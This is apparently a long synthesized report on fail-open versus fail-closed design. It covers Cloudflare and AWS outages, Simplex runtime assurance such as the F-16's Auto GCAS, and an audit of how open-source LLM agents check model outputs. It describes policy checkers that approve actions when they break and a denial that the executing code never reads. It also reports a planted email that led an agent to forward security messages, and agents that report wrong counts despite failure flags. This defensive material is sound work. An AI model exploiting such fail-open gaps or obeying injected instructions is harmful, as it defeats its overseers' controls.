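In its December plan, Cloudflare said it would review the "interface contracts" between its critical services and assume that every interface would fail at some point. It identified two places where it could have contained the November failure. The code that read the feature file could have fallen back on validated defaults. Failing that, the proxy could have let traffic through with a "passable classification" when the Bot Management module crashed. If that classification is an ordinary score, though, it is another default inside the normal range, and customers' rules will apply to it as if it had been measured. Cloudflare's report on the December outage describes a safer version, passing traffic without a score.

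Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the work was complete. Services now fall back to the last known good configuration if they can, and otherwise fail open or closed. Cloudflare chose between the two case by case, based on whether reduced service is better than none. For Bot Management, the proxy rejects a file it cannot read and keeps the old one, or lets the traffic through if there is no old one. Cloudflare had said in December 2025 that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

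The November outage supports this order, since the old file worked as soon as engineers tried it, and servers that had not yet loaded a bad file were fine. In December, a check at loading time would not have sent the servers back to the old setting, because the killswitch setting was valid when they loaded it and the error appeared only once requests ran through the later code. Another part of the policy now covers that case by spreading configuration changes gradually and having a monitoring system reverse them if errors rise.

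Cloudflare also adopted mandatory engineering rules, one of which requires every service to check the state of the services it depends on before it processes anything. Prince had similarly promised to treat the company's own configuration files like input from users. Both go against Meyer's advice that only one side should check a condition. But Cloudflare wrote both programs involved in the November outage, the one that made the file and the one that read it, and they were still inconsistent about the file's size, so a redundant check seems justified here.

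Cloudflare says the finished work would have prevented both outages, which is plausible. But the deletions of February 2026 came from the same work. Engineers had written the clean-up program to replace a risky manual step.

### When an old value is dangerous

An old value is safe as long as the thing it describes stays the same, but that can change suddenly, as it did at Google in July 2025. Pingoru's *We are investigating elevated error rates with multiple products in us-east1* (2025) reproduces Google's report of the incident. During a hardware replacement, someone disconnected the wrong switch and cut part of a network off from its control plane, the system that directs its traffic. The network kept running on the information it already had. Google calls this failing open, but in this report's terms it is failing stale. Monitoring raised an alert at 07:06 Pacific time, and at 07:39 engineers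 still saw no effect on customers. At 07:50 the layout of the network changed, so the old information was no longer correct. Some links became congested, data went missing, and full service did not return until 09:47.

A time limit alone would have been a poor safeguard, because the information was harmless for more than half an hour and then suddenly became harmful. The information should also have expired when the layout changed. This is difficult because a system that no longer receives updates may not learn of the change.

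A freshness check can itself be out of date, as in the October outage at AWS. One program regularly produced plans listing the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, and three others independently applied those plans to DNS. Each checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in force. One program was delayed so long that it overwrote a much newer plan that another had already applied. The faster program's routine clean-up then deleted the old plan as obsolete, although it was now in use. This left DynamoDB with no addresses in that region, and customers could not open new connections to it for almost three hours. A pipeline that relies on old values should therefore check their age at the moment of use, and its clean-up must never delete the version that is in use or serves as the fallback.

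How quickly an old value becomes a problem also depends on its use. An old feature file gets slowly worse as bot operators change their methods, but an old permissions list still gives access to an employee dismissed this morning. During the November outage, changes to Access settings failed or spread very slowly while existing sessions continued, so a company might not have been able to revoke someone's access. An old approval can therefore be a security breach, which is more serious than the nuisance an old refusal usually causes.

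### A simple cost rule

An operator can treat Cloudflare's question, whether reduced service is better than no service, as a comparison of three losses. Let p be the chance that an output is bad, given that it failed its check or that the check did not run. Let H be the loss from using a bad output, D the loss from withholding the output, and S the loss from using a substitute, including any mistakes the substitute makes. Using the output causes an average loss of pH. The operator should choose the option with the smallest loss among pH, D and S. If there is no substitute, the operator should use the output only if p is below D/H. Reviewers can help estimate p by examining a sample of the flagged outputs.

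The numbers below are invented. An online shop receives 1,000 requests that lack a valid bot score. Of these, 300 come from unwanted bots, which cost the shop 0.1 cents each, and 700 come from people, who are worth 3 cents each in expected profit. With an old feature file, the detector lets through six more bots than usual and blocks one more person. At the login of a company's internal network, one attempt in 1,000 comes from an intruder, who would do 50,000 euros of damage. Turning an employee away costs 20 euros in lost work. The substitute is a help desk that confirms identities by phone. Each call costs 10 euros, and one intruder in 20 deceives the help desk, which adds an average of 2.50 euros in damage per call.

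| Response | Bot scoring, per 1,000 requests | Login, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Use the output unchecked (pH) | 300 × 0.1 cents = €0.30 | 0.001 × €50,000 = €50 |
| Withhold it (D) | 700 × 3 cents = €21 | €20 |
| Use a substitute (S) | 6 × 0.1 + 1 × 3 cents = about €0.04 | €10 + €2.50 = €12.50 |

For bot scoring, using the old file is best, letting everyone in is second best, and blocking everyone is by far the worst. Cloudflare chose the same order. For the login, using the help desk is best, and if the help desk is closed, the login should let no one in.

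The result for bots depends heavily on H. If each bot did 7 cents of damage instead of 0.1 cents, failing open would cost the shop as much as failing closed. Bots that only load pages do far less damage than that, but bots that try stolen passwords could do more. Cloudflare cannot know H for every website, which is a good reason to let the customer choose.

### Where the rule goes wrong

Suppose that the login belongs to a control panel, and that a customer whose website is down loses 500 euros by being locked out. With p still at one in 1,000, pH is 50 euros, so under the rule, the system should let everyone in without a check. That would be a mistake, mainly because p would rise once attackers knew that the login was open. If one attempt in ten came from an intruder, pH would be 5,000 euros.

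Attackers may also be able to cause the failure themselves. FBI and CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default Multifactor Authentication* describes an intrusion at a non-governmental organisation that began as early as May 2021. The attackers guessed the password of a dormant account, registered their own device as its second factor, and used a flaw in Windows to become administrators. They then edited a file so that requests to Duo, the service that verified second factors, went to the organisation's own machine instead of Duo's server. By default, Duo for Windows let people log in if it could not reach the server, so a password alone was enough. The attackers collected passwords for more accounts and got into the organisation's email and cloud storage.

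The attackers first got in another way, but the fail-open setting disabled the second factor for every active account in the domain. For a rule like the one above, the relevant p is the probability that an output is bad given that the check itself has failed, which is close to one when an attacker has disabled the check. The same concern applies to an agent that approves actions when its policy check breaks, if text in its input can break the check.

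People can also choose to fail open manually. In November, some customers bypassed Cloudflare to keep their websites online and lost its filtering of attacks. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several well-known websites did this for about eight hours, and that criminal groups had probably noticed because the change is publicly visible. Turner gave no example of a successful attack but advised the companies to search their logs for one.

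H is often a guess, and a guess based on typical cases is usually too low. If 99 intruders in 100 do 1,000 euros of damage and the other does 5 million, the average is about 51,000 euros. Someone who has seen only the ordinary cases would estimate pH at one euro and open the login, but pH is actually about 51 euros, so the login should stay shut. When H is this uncertain, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with a high estimate and see whether the answer changes.

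The rule also treats harms of the same size alike, whether or not they can be undone. An employee can repeat a refused login an hour later, but the company cannot take back emails that an intruder has copied. Some of Cloudflare's deletions in February 2026 were likewise easier to reverse than others. Customers whose addresses the clean-up program had only withdrawn could restore them in the dashboard. For about 300 blocks, the program had also removed the settings that tied the addresses to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to rebuild those settings by hand and finished at 23:03, five hours after the deletions began. Tuber and Trumic announced a circuit breaker that will stop unusually fast or broad deletions until someone reviews them. This delays the actions that are hardest to reverse, whatever the estimate of pH.

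## Aircraft software that replaces an untrusted controller's output

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) proposes pairing a complex program that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can verify, along with verifiable code that switches between them. This design, the Simplex architecture, is a strict form of substitution. The paper also questions the belief, held by many engineers, that writing several different versions of a program makes a system more robust. In aviation, engineers have applied the Simplex architecture to errors by pilots and by neural networks.

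### A simple program behind a complex one

Simplex has four parts. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified backup can keep it safe. A monitor checks for danger, and a switch passes on the output of one controller or the other. The backup does not have to do the main controller's job. For example, a delivery robot's backup might only be able to stop the robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design.

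Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is simple and slow, but not a much faster program. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. The system then checks the order in one pass. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the system runs bubble sort instead. The result is always correct, whether a program or a person does the fast sorting.

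Sorting is an easy case because the system can check the output itself. Often nobody can tell whether a single steering command is correct. In Sha's solution, the switch accepts a command if the backup could still keep the system stable afterwards and rejects it otherwise, so a poor command can still pass.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new on the 777, while its secondary controller uses control laws that the Boeing 747 had used for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

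### When the backup has to take over

A system can meet every safety constraint and still be in a state from which the backup controller can't keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all safety constraints, and recoverable if the backup, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it can't brake in time to avoid the wall.

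Suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s must stop before a line. The backup brakes at 2 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the monitor detects the danger. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the vehicle needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 2) = 5 + 25 = 30 metres.

If the monitor acts at 29 metres, the vehicle stops one metre past the line. The required distance grows quickly when conditions are worse or measurements less certain:

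| Conditions | Latest distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| As above | 5 + 25 = 30 m |
| The position reading can be wrong by 3 m | 30 + 3 = 33 m |
| The delay is 1 s | 10 + 25 = 35 m |
| The vehicle speeds up at 2 m/s² during the 0.5 s delay | 5.25 + 30.25 = 35.5 m |
| The true speed can be 11 m/s when the sensor reads 10 | 5.5 + 30.25 = 35.75 m |
| A 1 s delay with both sensor errors | 11 + 30.25 + 3 = 44.25 m |
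| A wet road halves the braking to 1 m/s² | 5 + 50 = 55 m |

The vehicle may speed up during the delay because the untrusted controller still controls it until the brakes take effect. The monitor should therefore assume the worst command the controller could give in that time. It also has to allow for movement between its own checks. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle can travel another metre before the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common way to do this, which is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change in one time step.

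For a car and a line, a formula gives the recoverable region in advance. When the region is too complicated for a formula, the monitor can simulate the backup instead. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor predicts the state the proposed command would produce and simulates the backup from there. It accepts the command only if the simulated path violates no constraint and ends in a state already known to be safe, such as standing still. Otherwise, the backup takes over from the current state, which passed the same test one step earlier.

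### Handing control back

When the vehicle is stopped 3 metres before the line, it needs no braking distance, so a simple monitor would immediately return control to the untrusted controller. If that controller still commands full speed, the vehicle lurches forward and the monitor brakes again, in a repeating cycle that engineers call chattering.

Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the danger condition ends, and latched if it waits for a separate release condition. The release condition can be a fixed time, a particular state of the vehicle or a human decision. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a monitor that returns control once the system is safe and stable.

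But a safe state doesn't mean the controller has recovered. If it misread the line because of glare, it will probably keep misreading it until the light changes. A good release condition should also require evidence that the cause of the failure has gone.

### The collision system on the F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, flying another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

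Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as a Simplex system in which the pilot is the unverified controller. The monitor continuously predicts the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up, and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the predicted path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer, the system takes control. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

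The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. During its development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. A needless activation can therefore leave the pilot without the protection on every later flight. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command that operates many of its fighters, says the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions".

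A 1995 study defined nuisance activations by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers measured how much time remained at that point before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They counted an activation as nuisance-free if less than 1.5 seconds remained.

If the same limit applied to the vehicle in the example, the monitor would have to act between 45 and 30 metres from the line, because the vehicle travels 15 metres in 1.5 seconds at 10 m/s. The long delay and the two sensor errors together already require it to act at 44.25 metres, which uses up almost the whole window. A monitor that always assumed a wet road would brake at 55 metres, 2.5 seconds early on a dry road. Better sensors and shorter delays therefore also reduce false alarms.

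Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Both pages are undated, so the laboratory's figure may be older. Both organisations helped build the system, but the saves are believable, particularly when the pilot was unconscious. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, puts such crashes at 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The technology was added to the F-35 in 2019, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician servicing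 the F-16 version in March 2026.

Auto GCAS fails open, in that its requirements forbid an automatic recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is sensible because the pilot is usually awake and competent, so a few minutes without protection carry less risk than a manoeuvre based on false data. The choice would be harder if a neural network were flying instead, because nobody would be there to take over.

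More recent work has replaced the sudden switch with a gradual one. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails on a modified F-16. It blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre using a weight λ, which ranges from 0, where the pilot's command passes unchanged, to 1, where the backup has full control. λ rises as the aircraft approaches the edge of the region from which the backup can still recover. The team ran 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, g-forces and flight area. All the limits held, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Guardrails can also supervise an AI controller, but in these flights it supervised a person.

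### A neural network that steers on the ground

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an earlier experiment with a learned controller at Collins Aerospace. A neural network estimates the position of a runway's or taxiway's centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by this estimate. Standard aviation practice requires evidence that software does what its requirements state and nothing else, but engineers cannot trace the parts of a neural network to requirements.

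The team therefore added monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in other ways:

- The GPS monitor, the preferred source, adds up velocity readings over time.
- The vision monitor finds the line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings, starting from the last good estimate, when neither of the others is available.

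A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and another program then commands normal speed, a slowdown or a halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. A separate monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, and the system uses the result to recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. A good release condition needs this kind of evidence about the controller.

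Stopping an aircraft on a runway creates problems of its own, so the team wanted to avoid unnecessary stops. The slow command helps by shortening the stopping distance and giving the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. In the braking example, halving the speed to 5 m/s cuts the required distance from 30 metres to 8.75 metres.

The team tested the design with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One learned only from morning images and then had to steer at 16:00. Another learned only from afternoon images and ran at 12:00. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

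The test shows that the design can contain a serious, realistic training fault. But Cofer reports neither the number of runs nor the number of unnecessary stops, so the results do not show how often the system would fail or how much it would slow traffic. The vision monitor is also less independent of the network than the monitors that use GPS or inertial measurements, because it and the network both depend on camera images. Bad light could therefore mislead both, much as one design fault disabled both inertial units on Flight 501.

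Later work on taxiing has focused on errors in perception. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) studies a network that estimates an aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline, and adds a shield that allows for mistakes in those estimates. *GUARDIAN* (2026) presents a filter for cases where an attacker makes small changes to what the aircraft observes. In one example, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s leaves the safe area under such an attack, but stays on the runway when it starts from the same point with the filter on. The filter works with a set of possible positions instead of a single estimate, much like the extra 3 metres for position error in the table. Each step took about 0.032 seconds to compute, well within the 0.1 seconds between steps.

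### What F3269 requires

Cofer's team used the 2017 edition of F3269, a standard for this kind of architecture. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft, but its worked example is a ground collision system in which a pilot can be the unverified component. The standard sets requirements for every part except the unverified one:

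- An input manager must check incoming data for valid values and for consistency with known behaviour, and the backup may use only data that has passed.
- The designer must work out where the system provides protection, and operators may rely on it only there.
- The designer must account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
- The backup's output must be ready when the monitor selects it, and exactly one source may control the aircraft at any time.
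- The system must detect and handle failures in its own monitor, switch and backup.

The system is protected only where a monitor can detect the danger and a backup can deal with it. In the braking example, the monitor might have the line's position only on mapped roads, and the brakes might reach 2 m/s² only on dry roads. The system would then be protected only on dry, mapped roads, and adding more maps would not help on wet ones.

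The standard also distinguishes the threshold at which the backup takes over (the 30-metre point in the example) from the bound that the system must never cross (the line). Crossing the threshold is a normal event, but the whole system has failed if it crosses the bound.

ASTM recommends, but does not require, that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent chattering. The history of Auto GCAS suggests that false alarms deserve more weight wherever a person can turn the protection off. ASTM also advises designers not to use the architecture as an excuse for a poor main controller.

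### Where the guarantee ends

Simplex depends on trustworthy measurements. If the measured distance to the line is 40 metres when the true distance is 25, the monitor will act too late, however good its logic is. Extra margin covers errors of a known size. A sensor that freezes or comes under an attacker's control can be wrong by any amount, so the system needs independent sources or a way to detect the failure.

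The monitor and the backup must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if an operating system fault crashes either of them. Sha's 2008 paper includes a plan to implement the backup in hardware for this reason.

There must also be a backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Cars can stop, fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Two backups can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If the system avoids the ground first, the recovery may carry the aircraft over the boundary.

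Finally, this approach depends on computing the recoverable region, and Singletary and colleagues note that exact methods become impractical for systems with many variables. Simulating the backup avoids this problem, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach. Both methods also rely on a model of the vehicle, so a proof can fail if the real vehicle behaves differently from the model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats knowledge of this region as the main constraint on switching.

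The backup doesn't always need advance verification. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, although they sometimes produced unsafe commands. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the backup can keep generating escape plans while the monitor checks each one. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. This resembles failing stale, but it is safer than reusing an old sensor reading because the old plan already covers the time ahead.

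### Which agent tasks have a backup

Language-model agents fit this scheme only in part. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the possible failures of such agents in advance. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) adds that these failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols, not from hardware faults or explicit logic errors. According to that paper, how to adapt Simplex to these failures is an open question.

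Auto GCAS works even when the pilot is unconscious, which is neither a hardware fault nor a logic error, because it only has to predict where the aircraft will go. For many agents, the cause of a failure is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than predicting and reversing its effects. No equation predicts what will follow from an email or a changed database, and no standard manoeuvre undoes the result.

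Some software tasks have a complete backup, as Sha's sorting program does. Its output can be checked exactly, and a slower verified program can always produce the answer. If the slower program is fast enough, Hobbs and colleagues would advise using it alone. An agent that drives a vehicle can also have a backup if the vehicle can stop safely.

In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes an action to the operators of an industrial plant, and a separate evaluator decides whether the action is eligible and reports the first check it failed. *ADMITBench* borrows Simplex's separation between an untrusted component and a trusted check, but it has no real-time switch to a backup and does not claim Simplex's formal guarantees.

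The invoice pipeline is similar. No simple verified program can read every PDF, so there is no substitute for the model's output. Quarantine is safe only temporarily, so the gate has to act early enough for someone to resolve the problem before the invoice is due. If a review takes three days, quarantining the invoice one day before the deadline is too late to prevent a late payment.

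## How 40 open-source agents check what their models return

A gate helps only if its conditions cover what can go wrong. In October 2026, Weng and colleagues published a study of how often this is true of language-model agents. They examined 496 model calls, meaning places in the code where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. The calls come from 40 popular open-source systems with 13.4 million lines of code in total, including coding agents such as Codex and Gemini CLI, web-browsing agents, research tools and personal assistants.

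One reply can contain several outputs, such as a tool to run and a comment for the user, so the 496 calls produce 917 outputs. About 48% of these can reach either control flow, where they decide what the program does next, or an interpreter that runs them as code. Of those, 73% never reach a person, so no user can notice an error before it takes effect. These figures show where outputs can go, not how often they change what happens.

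Many of these outputs are free text rather than a choice from a fixed list. When a reply names files, Aider, a coding assistant, adds them all to the chat. Other outputs go into another model's prompt. In six systems these hand-offs form chains, with up to 12 steps in STORM. Including outputs that reach a decision through a chain raises the share from 48% to 54%.

### How to find a check that does not exist

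Reading a program shows which checks it has, but a missing check leaves no trace in the code. Someone who reads the code first also tends to accept its omissions. Weng and colleagues therefore split the analysis among four AI agents, all running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and restricted what each could see:

- The first agent reads the code and describes the call's job: its inputs, what it must produce, and who uses the result. It must leave out the existing checks. Every sentence has to stay true if someone replaced the current prompt format, parser and error handling.
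- The second agent sees only this description. It lists the ways in which the call could fail and derives the expected contract, the constraints that would prevent those failures.
- The third agent sees only the code and extracts the implemented contract, the constraints that the program really enforces.
- The fourth agent compares the two contracts.

The second agent may include a constraint only if it can describe a specific failure that would happen without it. The constraint must also not reject legitimate output or repeat another constraint. These rules should keep the expected contract short, and the median is four constraints for each job a call does.

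The fourth agent gives each expected constraint one of five verdicts. The table shows how often it gave each verdict across the 2,699 expected constraints. The examples are invented and use the rule that an invoice's vendor must be in the register.

| Verdict | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 37% | Code looks up the vendor number of every record before the matcher runs |
| Partial | 39% | Code looks up the number for PDF invoices, but not for scanned ones |
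| Missing | 15% | Nothing in the program concerns the register |
| Conflicting | 5% | If the lookup fails, the program marks the vendor as valid |
| Misplaced | 4% | The prompt asks for a registered vendor, and no code checks the answer |

Every verdict except "satisfied" counts as a gap, so 63% of the expected constraints have one. A single uncovered path is enough for a "partial" verdict, so some of these checks may work nearly all the time.

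Three of the study's authors reviewed the agents' work and made 17,428 judgements. Two judged each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They checked every item in the smaller steps and a sample of up to 40 items per system in the two largest steps. When they judged whether an expected constraint was necessary, they could not see the code either.

The reviewers' agreement is between 0.91 and 0.99 for every step on Gwet's AC1, the measure Weng and colleagues rely on, but Cohen's kappa falls to 0.33 for the question of whether a description was free of implementation details. Both measure agreement beyond chance, but they estimate chance agreement differently. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 items, both approve 94, and each rejects three that the other approves. They agree on 94% of the items, but kappa is about −0.03 because two people who each approved 97% at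 random would agree about as often. AC1 is 0.94. The study's reviewers thus agreed that most items were right, but agreed less about which ones were wrong.

The expected contract remains a judgement, and Weng and colleagues accept that other analysts might include slightly different constraints. The main danger in their design is that the first agent, which has seen the code, passes the code's omissions on to the second. They have good evidence that this did not happen often. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as not neutral, and leaving those out changes the gap rate by less than one percentage point. Also, 15% of the expected constraints have no counterpart in the code, so the second agent was not just restating existing checks. Unnecessary constraints are harder to rule out, because the reviewers worked from the agents' drafts and could easily have approved a constraint that merely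 seemed plausible.

### Requested, checked or impossible to break

A constraint can have three strengths, which differ in what it takes to break it.

If a constraint appears only in the prompt, nothing enforces it. TradingAgents, a group of agents that analyses the stock market, asks one of its models for at most eight market indicators, by their exact names. The code checks only whether the reply contains a tool call, so a ninth indicator or a misspelt name would pass, although a few lines of code could catch either.

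If a constraint is code-checked, the program rejects or repairs any value that breaks the rule. UFO, an agent that operates Windows, validates each reply against a fixed set of fields and types. A reply that breaks such a rule can get through only if the check has a bug.

A model cannot break a capability-bound constraint because it has no means to do so. TradingAgents gives an analyst four tools, so the analyst cannot call a fifth, whatever its reply contains. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, which documents the rules for that agent's tools, says that the program similarly removes a tool from the list the model sees if a rule denies it outright. The guarantee covers only the tools that are withheld, and the analyst can still use its four tools badly.

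In the invoice pipeline, "do not pay anyone" in the extraction prompt would be prompt-only. A gate that blocks payment requests from the extraction step would be code-checked. Leaving the payment tool out of that step would be capability-bound, and is also the least work.

The 40 systems implement 5,017 constraints, of which 70.5% are code-checked and 7.6% are capability-bound. The remaining 22% or so are prompt-only, meaning that the system only asks the model to follow them. These include 268 constraints on form, such as limits on the length of a list, which code could always check. The prompt-only share is about the same for calls whose outputs can steer the program (20.5%) as for other calls (22.1%).

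Moving a rule from the prompt into code helps but does not fix every failure. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios and compared instructions in the prompt with a guardrail that intervenes while the agent acts. The guardrail raised accuracy by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points more than the instructions did. It recovered about a fifth of the failures, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

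### Many checks and few complete contracts

In the 40 systems, code checks something both before the request and after the reply in 82% of model calls. But only 26 of the 492 calls with an expected contract (5.3%) meet all of its requirements, and the median call meets a third of them.

The 63% gap rate is a better guide to the state of the code than the 5.3% figure, which makes the code look worse than it is because it counts only calls that meet every constraint. If a call had four independent constraints and each were met 37% of the time, only about 2% of calls (0.37⁴) would meet all four. Even if developers raised the 37% to 90%, about a third of calls would still miss at least one.

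Code checks 97% of the postconditions that the systems implement, but there is a gap in 72% of all the postconditions that the calls need, whether implemented or not. Suppose the harness in the invoice pipeline removes stray text around the record, then tests that the record parses, that no field is missing, and that every amount is a number. All four constraints are in code, so the first measure is 100%. Together they satisfy only the first of the four conditions in the invoice contract and leave the currency, the sum and the vendor unchecked, so the gap rate is 75%.

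The real systems have a similar imbalance. After a reply arrives, their most common constraints extract the usable text (557 cases) or handle errors and retries (479). Only 114 check whether a value is in a permitted set or range. Developers have put more work into keeping the program running than into checking whether a reply is acceptable. That is understandable, since a reply that doesn't parse crashes the program during development, while a wrong vendor number goes unnoticed until someone complains.

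Within the 40 systems, size made almost no difference to the gap rate, and even the best system had gaps in a third of its expected constraints. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), which covers 157 open-source agent projects, also found that quality checks are common but cover agents' workflows unevenly. Both studies leave out private systems. A company that pays invoices automatically may have stricter checks than a free coding assistant because it has more to lose from a mistake, but fewer outsiders can read its code and report what is missing.

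### Five ways to approve an action and one to deny it

Gemini CLI has an optional policy check that uses a model to decide whether the program should allow a proposed action, deny it or ask the user. If the model returns no usable verdict, the check allows the action.

Five of the code's six return paths allow the action, including three that handle a failed request or reply. The code can deny an action only if the model's reply parses. If no policy exists for a tool, the code still calls the model for a verdict, but with an empty policy.

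Five of the check's six paths lead to approval, but the paths are not equally common, so the check does not necessarily approve five actions in six. Normally, almost every request returns a reply that parses, and the check may then work well. The other paths matter when the model service is down or when something in the proposed action confuses the model that judges it. Testers who try only clear examples of good and bad actions will never reach those paths.

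This seems to be the "context-aware security checker" that Gemini CLI's settings page lists as off by default. The setting's internal name, Conseca, comes from a design that makes this kind of failure less likely. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes that a model write a policy once for each task, using only information that an attacker cannot easily change. Ordinary code then checks every proposed action against that policy. For answering urgent work emails, the policy might allow messages only from the user, only to company addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid deleting anything.

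In a small test of 20 tasks, their agent completed 12 on average with such policies and 14 without any. The researchers also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With a policy, it could forward them only when the task was to carry out the requests in urgent emails. The model can still write a bad policy, but once the policy exists, no model judges the individual actions, so an empty reply cannot approve one.

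Gemini CLI could fix its check within the existing design by returning "ask the user", already one of the three permitted answers, whenever the check breaks. If no user is present, the program's separate rule-based engine already treats "ask the user" as a denial.

### A denial that no code reads

Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, has a policy engine that checks the actions the model proposes. Weng and colleagues tested the engine with a click that it should have stopped. The engine denied the click in every run, but the code that carries out actions never read the decision, and the click went through in four runs out of five.

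In this case the policy engine checked the right condition and reached the right verdict, so a review of the engine alone would find nothing wrong, and a count of safeguards would include it. Engineers sometimes run a new rule this way on purpose, to see how many false alarms it causes before they let it block anything. Others may then wrongly assume the rule is in force. A useful test therefore sends a forbidden action and checks whether it happened, rather than whether the engine returned "deny".

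A consumer can also read a verdict and ignore it, especially if the consumer is a model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes agents that had to report a count from APIs, some of which returned wrong results without an error message. With no guard, seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with such a fault. The agents noticed when a flag marked a result as failed, but usually gave a number anyway. A second model that saw the check results and gave advice lowered the share only to 71.2%.

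The researchers' method, SilentGuard, withholds the failed value and accepts only counts that pass the check. It reduced wrong answers to 1.7% and left accuracy on fault-free runs unchanged at 84.9%. A variant with the same acceptance rule left the failed value visible. Between 0.5% and 24.8% of the variant's answers were wrong, depending on the model, because agents kept sending new queries until one passed.

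This is some of the clearest evidence for quarantine over a warning, at least when the consumer is a model. However, withholding values leaves more tasks unanswered, and someone still has to deal with those. When a quarter of the tasks contained a fault, agents with no guard answered 90% of all tasks and agents with SilentGuard answered 67%. The difference is close to the share of faulty tasks, so the guard was probably withholding mainly the answers it should.

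### A gate that looks for the word "No"

STORM's topic gate rejects a topic if the model's reply starts with "No" and approves it otherwise. A "No" should come with a numbered reason. The table uses invented replies to compare this gate with one that requires the exact reply "Yes." to approve a topic.

| What comes back | STORM's gate | A gate that requires "Yes." |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | Approves | Approves |
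| "No. The input violates reason 2" | Rejects | Does not approve |
| "no" | Approves | Does not approve |
| "I can't judge this topic." | Approves | Does not approve |
| "Nothing is wrong with this topic." | Rejects | Does not approve |
| An error instead of a reply | Rejects | Does not approve |

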